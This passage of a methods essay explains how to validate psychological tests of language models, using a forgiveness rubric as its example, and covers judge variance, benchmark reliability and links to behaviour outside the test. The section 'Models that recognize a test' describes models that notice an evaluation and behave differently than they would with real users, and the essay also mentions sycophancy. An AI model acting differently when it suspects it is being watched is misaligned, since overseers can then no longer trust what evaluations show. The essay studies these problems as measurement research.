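With a usable set of messages, the researcher can ask how precisely the test separates models. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, answers this by dividing the variance of the scores among its sources. Several judges score the replies of every model to every scenario, and the researcher estimates four variances:

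- $V_m$ reflects differences between the models' overall averages. This is what the test should detect.
- $V_{ms}$ reflects differences that depend on the scenario. One model may be forgiving about friends and harsh about money, and another the reverse.
- $V_{mj}$ reflects differences that depend on the judge, for example if one judge is more generous to a certain model's style.
- $V_{res}$ is everything else, including chance variation between replies.

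With $n_s$ scenarios and $n_j$ judges, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{mj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{V_{res}}{n_s n_j}}$$

The coefficient is near 1 when another sample of scenarios and judges would separate the models in almost the same way. If the four variances are 4, 20, 2 and 24, in hundredths of a squared point on the 1-to-5 rubric, the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With 40 scenarios and one judge, the coefficient is then 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.6) = 0.56.

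Anand also gives the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect as $1.96\sqrt{2E}$, where $E$ is the sum of the last three terms in the denominator.

| Scenarios | Judges | Verdicts per model | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.49 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.40 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 0.69 | 0.37 points |
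| 40 | 3 | 120 | 0.75 | 0.32 points |

Adding a second judge helps more than writing ten times as many scenarios, because $V_{mj}$ is divided only by the number of judges. With one judge, the coefficient can't exceed 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, however many scenarios the researcher writes. With 40 scenarios and one judge, a model that averages 4.1 isn't clearly more forgiving than one that averages 3.7.

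A study with only one judge can't detect the problem. The judge's preference for certain models looks like a real difference between them, so the researcher would attribute a variance of 4 + 2 = 6 to the models. The remaining variance of 44, divided by 40 scenarios, is 1.1, and the coefficient would be 6 / 7.1 = 0.85 instead of 0.56. Zhu makes the same point about reliability statistics in general, arguing that a single judge's errors merge with the other sources of variance and that only correct labels or varying the judge can separate them.

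Adding judges doesn't expose a bias they all share, such as a preference for gentle prose. The formula counts the effect of that bias as a real difference between models, so $V_m$ and the coefficient both go up. To find such a bias, the researcher needs human labels and the edited replies used to test judges of overclaiming. Zhu also recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions.

The coefficient applies to comparisons between models. A judge that scores every model half a point too high doesn't change their order, so the formula leaves out how lenient judges are overall and how much scenarios tend to attract forgiving advice from all models. Both affect claims about level, such as "the model averages 4.1", so the researcher has to include their variances in the error for those claims.

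### Evidence on benchmark size

Anand estimated these variances for real benchmarks from 350,000 verdicts. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each), rating each answer three times from 0 to 5. The questions came from three widely used chatbot benchmarks and a set Anand selected. With one judge, even unlimited questions could not raise the coefficient above 0.60 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.79 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

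These ceilings depend on the judges. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for MT-Bench rose to 0.798, and the ceilings for the other three question sets exceeded 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable reliability. A researcher therefore can't use Anand's figures for a forgiveness rubric and should estimate the variances in a pilot study.

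At the benchmarks' usual sizes, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.41 to 1.24 points for the difference to be clear. The median improvement in 60 comparisons from published papers was 0.28 points. Many reported improvements may therefore be too small for these benchmarks to confirm, although the papers didn't all use the same judges or scoring instructions as Anand.

Better instructions can reduce the number of judges needed. On the same questions, a coefficient of 0.8 required 18 judges with a general rubric but 3 with MT-Bench's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers. Advice about Dana has no reference answer, but sample replies for each score might provide some of the same benefit.

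Asking judges which of two answers is better raised the ceiling to 0.986. It also introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Judges could compare two replies to Dana's friend in both orders, but this would rank the models without measuring how forgiving their advice is.

Keeping the scenarios that separate the models best can also raise the coefficient. In Anand's small pilot, selecting questions this way increased the variance between systems by roughly two orders of magnitude. However, the selected scenarios may not cover a psychological construct well. They may be those in which one model refuses to answer, or they may all concern money. Experts should therefore review the coverage again after the selection.

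ImpactBench shows why a large number of conversations isn't enough. Each model had 4,854, but a single judge scored them all. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behavior 2.1 percentage points more often than GPT-5.6 Luna (95% interval 0.4 to 3.8). As Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge, that interval treats the judge's verdicts as fixed, so another judge might not confirm the difference. Luna was also the judge, and it ranked second of the ten models both at showing desirable behavior and at avoiding harmful behavior. It may deserve that rank, but a judge from another developer would make the result more convincing.

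### Related and unrelated constructs

A precise forgiveness score could still be measuring deference. To check this, the researcher gives the same models a test of deference, a test of caution and a second measure of forgiveness in a different format, such as drafting a message to the person who did wrong. The two forgiveness measures should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the test of deference or caution. If the models that score high on forgiveness are mainly those that tell users what they want to hear, "forgiveness" is the wrong name for what the scale measures.

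The difference in format matters because scores on two questionnaires can correlate for reasons unrelated to the constructs they measure. Jung and colleagues found the relationships expected from research on humans. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. Endorsing authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, at 0.43, and endorsing fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. They count these results as convergent evidence.

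The evidence is weak, though. With 17 models, the 95% interval around 0.47 runs from about 0 to 0.8. A model trained to reject offensive statements would also score low on both sexism and racism, however it behaves in other tasks. Jung and colleagues also tested the models' behavior in other tasks.

### Predicting behavior outside the test

For each questionnaire, they chose a task in which the same attribute could affect a user:

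- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words from five lists, such as words about ability and about warmth, and measured how far their use followed gender stereotypes.
- For racism, the models recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities to users who described themselves as white or Black. The researchers compared the neighborhoods on income, rent, unemployment and other indicators.
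- For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice followed a moral principle such as care or respect for authority, and matched human labels on 88% of 100 replies.

The questionnaires predicted none of these behaviors well. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. Models that rejected racist statements more firmly tended to show a larger gap between their recommendations for white and Black users. Within model families, larger models often had better questionnaire scores but more biased recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that a direct question about a sensitive topic may trigger safety training that a request for a letter doesn't.

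The outside task needs validating too. The published list of "communal" words for the reference letters contains "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", so letters about women get more communal words from grammar alone. If the researchers used the list as published, part of each model's sexism score depends on how often its letters use pronouns, which could hide a real link between the questionnaire and sexist language. This can't explain the results for racism, because that task used no word lists.

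Of the three tasks, the morality task is the most like a converted scale, because it consists of requests for advice and a judge scores the replies. The questionnaire predicted this advice poorly, even though both were meant to measure the same moral principles. So someone who converts the questionnaire into such a test can't assume the two measure the same thing.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested personality in a similar way. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. They then played a card game that measures risk-taking, sorted words in a test of stereotypes, and answered factual questions while rating their own confidence. In a test of sycophancy, they answered moral dilemmas and then saw a user disagree. For most pairs of trait and task, research on people suggested whether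 a higher trait score should go with more or less of the behavior.

About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. Part of the analysis compared runs of the same model with different prompts and settings, so the weak links may partly reflect noise, as with the 100 runs of GPT-4.

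A second experiment avoids this weakness. Han and colleagues told the models to act as an agreeable person, and their self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy showed only weak and inconsistent signs of the instruction. An instruction to show self-regulation likewise changed the self-ratings but had no clear effect on risk-taking. So a large, deliberate change in the questionnaire score came with little change in behavior. The sycophancy result alone is open to question, because an agreeable person needn't give way on a moral question, but the risk-taking result points in the same direction.

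Both studies tested questionnaires on models that are now old, so they don't show that a scale converted into scenarios would fail today. Test scores can also correlate with behavior outside the test. In one test cited by Lin, adapted from a measure of implicit associations, models' attitudes to neutral words correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text they later wrote. The test and the writing task were very similar, which probably raised the correlation.

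For the forgiveness test, the researcher could use conversations about quarrels that real users have agreed to share, and have each model write the next reply. Readers who don't know which model wrote a reply, or how that model scored on the test, would rate the advice. In a separate task, an assistant with access to the user's calendar would draw up a guest list, and the notes would include both Dana's broken promises and her apology. The researcher should also record how well a simple measure, such as average reply length, predicts the results.

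With 20 models, a correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to estimate the strength of the link precisely. As with the guardedness questionnaire, retraining one model and checking whether its test score and its replies to users change together would give clearer evidence.

### Models that recognize a test

The outside tasks are also useful because a model that recognizes an evaluation may answer differently than it would answer a user. Even a very precise score would then measure only its behavior in tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite reports from AI developers and independent researchers that models increasingly show awareness of being tested.

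A model might behave better when it suspects a test, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which some models continued to behave badly after recognizing one. They note that this bad behavior might also be a performance. For ImpactBench, they adjusted the instructions for the simulated users and checked the conversations for leaked instructions. Their work is evidence that researchers in 2026 take the problem seriously, but they couldn't determine how often the models recognized the test or whether this changed the results.

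In the forgiveness test, the researcher could edit real messages to look more like test items, with tidy grammar and exactly two options, while keeping the facts. A separate copy of each model would classify which messages look like tests, because asking in the same conversation would hint that the message is a test. If the models advise forgiveness more often when a message looks like a test, the researcher can't use the scores to describe their advice to users. The difference wouldn't prove that recognizing a test changed the advice, since tidy messages might call for different advice for other reasons. STAR's format of two options and a two-sentence limit is probably easy to recognize, so it would be a good place to start.

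### How much evidence a narrow claim needs

Few projects could complete every step in this plan, and researchers disagree about which ones a modest claim requires. Whenever a researcher describes a model in psychological terms, Lin asks for nearly all of them, including evidence on internal structure, how the model arrives at its answers and the consequences of using the scores. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha because nobody knows what a proper sample of language models would be. In Kane's approach, researchers test the assumptions behind a particular interpretation, so a narrower interpretation has fewer assumptions to test.

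| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond the row above |
|---|---|
| The model advised forgiveness in 74% of its replies to these 40 messages | Accurate verdicts and repeated runs |
| The model tends to advise forgiveness after everyday wrongs | Good coverage of such wrongs, parallel wordings and several judges |
| The model gives real users more forgiving advice than its rival does | Judge errors that don't favor either model, and results from real conversations |
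| The model is forgiving | Consistent behavior outside advice, and evidence against deference, caution and politeness as explanations |

The first claim doesn't need factor analysis because it isn't about a single tendency behind the replies. Someone who sides with Lin could object that the word "forgiveness" and a single percentage already suggest one. If the model always advises forgiving friends and hardly ever advises forgiving colleagues, 74% is accurate but misleading. Reporting the results for friends and colleagues separately would address this objection with little extra work.

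The narrow claim can therefore be defended with much less evidence than Lin requires, but it is of little use. A developer who chooses a model because of the 74% is predicting how it will advise people who weren't in the test, and that prediction needs the evidence in the third row. The claim "the model is forgiving" is broader still because it also covers what the model does when someone deceives or insults it.

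Lin's rules for naming a measure help match the claim to the evidence. By default, the name describes the measured behavior, such as "advice to let a grievance go". A name that refers to the human trait, such as "forgiveness-like advice", needs an explicit argument that part of the theory still applies. Lin reserves the plain name "forgiveness" for tests that have been shown to work equivalently in people and models.

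A public summary can easily lose these distinctions, as ImpactBench's does. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues state that passing a metric on agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Yet their public label, modeled on nutrition labels, gives GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 a D- for "Promotes Agency". A parent or teacher will probably read the grade as a measure of how the assistant affects people. The heading "Left decisions to the user in simulated conversations" would be clumsier, but it would describe what the judge scored.
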